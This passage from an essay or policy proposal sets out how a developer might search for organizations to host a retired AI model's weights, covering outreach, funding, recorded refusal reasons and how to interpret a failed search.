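3. Approach at least ten suitable organizations of at least three kinds. If each has a 10% chance of accepting and they decide independently, ten requests have a 65% chance of producing a host and twenty have an 88% chance. Variety matters because similar organizations tend to refuse for the same reason. Spiro Nikolouzos ended up in a nursing home, and a search limited to intensive care units would never have found it. For a dangerous model the organizer should approach only hosts that already meet the security requirements, even if there are just two.

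4. Start a year before retirement. Sixty days is too short for a university's lawyers, let alone for a funding application. Developers could easily start sooner. Anthropic already publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each active model, and for Claude Fable 5.2 that is November 9, 2027.

5. Record the reasons for every refusal. The organizer should ask whether the host would take the model if money and hardware were no obstacle, and then whether it can take it now. It should also ask what would change the answer, much as Texas hospitals must now ask whether a tracheostomy would make a patient easier to place. If three hosts would accept with protection against lawsuits, Larch can decide whether to offer it. Refusals with no reason should go into the record as exactly that.

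6. Attach the money to the model. Avalon Place first refused Nikolouzos because nobody had arranged his insurance, and a model that arrives without funding will meet the same response. The developer should pay into a separate account that goes to whichever host accepts and moves on with the model if that host later gives it up. Larch's $760,000 covers 20 years at about $51,000 a year: $27,500 for the reserved GPUs at AWS's rate, $20,000 for an engineer's time and the rest for storage and routine checks. The easiest time to set this aside is at release, while the model is earning money.

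### What a failed search would show

Suppose twelve organizations decline to host Larch. Five say it costs too much, three have no suitable machine, two can't secure the weights, one is a competitor, and one has examined the model's research record and thinks nobody will ever need it. Only the last has given an opinion on whether the model is worth keeping.

The cost of hosting a model depends on its size and how often people use it. A model that a thousand published experiments relied on needs the same GPUs as an equally large one that nobody studied. If hosts are equally likely to refuse both because of cost, such refusals don't change the odds that a model is valuable, however many hosts refuse. Refusals based on security mostly reflect the host's defenses. They can be more common for the models that matter most to safety researchers, because the abilities that make a model dangerous to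 store can also make it important to study.

The record should distinguish the answer "we can't guard this" from "nobody should keep this". If several qualified reviewers gave the second answer after testing the model, that would be a reason to consider deletion.

A failed search shows that nobody on the list would take the model on the terms offered. That is unsurprising if the organizer asked for permanent public service without funding. But if ten archives refused to store a harmless model with the full cost paid, money could not be the explanation, and the organizer should look at the confidentiality terms, the legal risks and whether archivists think the model matters.

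The developer should keep the weights after a failed search and set a date to try again, because many refusals will go out of date. If computing costs fell by 10% a year, the $315,000 machine would cost about $110,000 in ten years, and a university that had said no could reasonably change its answer.
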